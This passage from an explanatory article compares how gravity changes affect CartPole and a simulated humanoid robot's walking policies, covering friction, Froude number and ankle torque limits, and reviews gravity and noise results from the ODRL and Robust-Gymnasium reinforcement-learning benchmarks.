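The benefit did not extend to other changes. The policy trained on flat ground with varied gravity survived 29% of episodes on uneven ground on Earth. Training on rough ground fixed this, but that policy survived 13% of episodes on flat sand on Earth. Only the policy that also trained on simulated soil handled both, surviving 98% of episodes on flat sand.

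### What contact and many joints add

The force on the cart in CartPole is 10 newtons at any gravity. A walking robot moves by friction with the ground, which is limited by how hard the robot presses down. With the friction coefficient of 0.5 in Casadesus Vila and colleagues' tests, the strongest possible braking on flat ground falls from 4.9 m/s² on Earth to 0.8 m/s² on the Moon. Lower gravity makes CartPole easier in every respect. It also makes a walking robot fall more slowly, but it reduces the robot's grip.

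Gravity also affects when the G1's feet leave the ground, whereas CartPole's cart always stays on its track. Engineers compare gaits using the Froude number, $v^2/(gL)$, where $v$ is walking speed and $L$ is leg length. At 1 metre per second, the G1's Froude number is 0.13 on Earth and 0.79 on the Moon. A body vaulting over a stiff leg loses contact with the ground when this number exceeds 1, so a speed that is ordinary for walking on Earth is close to the limit on the Moon. All the groups of policies spent some time with both feet off the ground at lunar gravity, but none did at Earth gravity.

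Each of the robot's joints also has its own torque limit. In five of the six kinds of Moon-trained policy, the ankles reached theirs under Earth's gravity while the knees and hips stayed below theirs. The policies had learned to stand in a crouch, which overloaded the ankles at the robot's full weight. If the robot stands on one foot, an ankle at its limit of 25 newton-metres can hold the body's centre of mass about 8 centimetres in front of the joint on Earth. On the Moon the figure would be 46 centimetres, well beyond the end of a 20-centimetre sole, so the limit hardly matters there. CartPole's recoverable range shrinks with gravity in the same proportion, but the cart has only one motor and no choice of posture.

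CartPole gives the right direction for the result. A policy that copes with strong gravity should usually manage weaker gravity, and the reverse is less likely. But nobody could have predicted from CartPole that a sixfold decrease in gravity would make an Earth-trained humanoid fall in a quarter to a third of its episodes.

### Gravity in other robot benchmarks

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that includes gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times normal for four simulated robots, which are a four-legged "ant", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". It tests adaptation, because the agent may collect a limited amount of experience in the changed environment. In the main comparison, the agents took a million steps under normal physics and 100,000 under the new physics.

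ODRL reports a normalised score,

$$\text{NS} = 100 \times \frac{J_\pi - J_r}{J_e - J_r},$$

where $J_\pi$ is the agent's return, $J_r$ that of a random policy and $J_e$ that of an expert. A hard environment therefore doesn't automatically count against the agent, provided that the expert is close to the best achievable return. But the main gravity result averages the ant and the walker at half and at five times normal gravity. An algorithm that did well at half gravity and badly at five times could get the same average as one with the opposite strengths.

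No algorithm performed best under every kind of change. Lyu and colleagues were surprised by how well plain SAC often did when trained on mixed data from both environments. Training under normal physics and then fine-tuning in the new environment often gave worse results when gravity changed.

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues (2025), covers disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce results from it for random noise under unchanged gravity. A PPO policy for the half-cheetah, trained without noise, scored 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the score to 3,790 when added to actions and to 901 when added to observations. Equal amounts of noise may not be equally severe, but the large loss from noisy observations resembles the finding in *Fast TRAC* that shifted sensor readings harmed PPO far more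 than gravity changes did.
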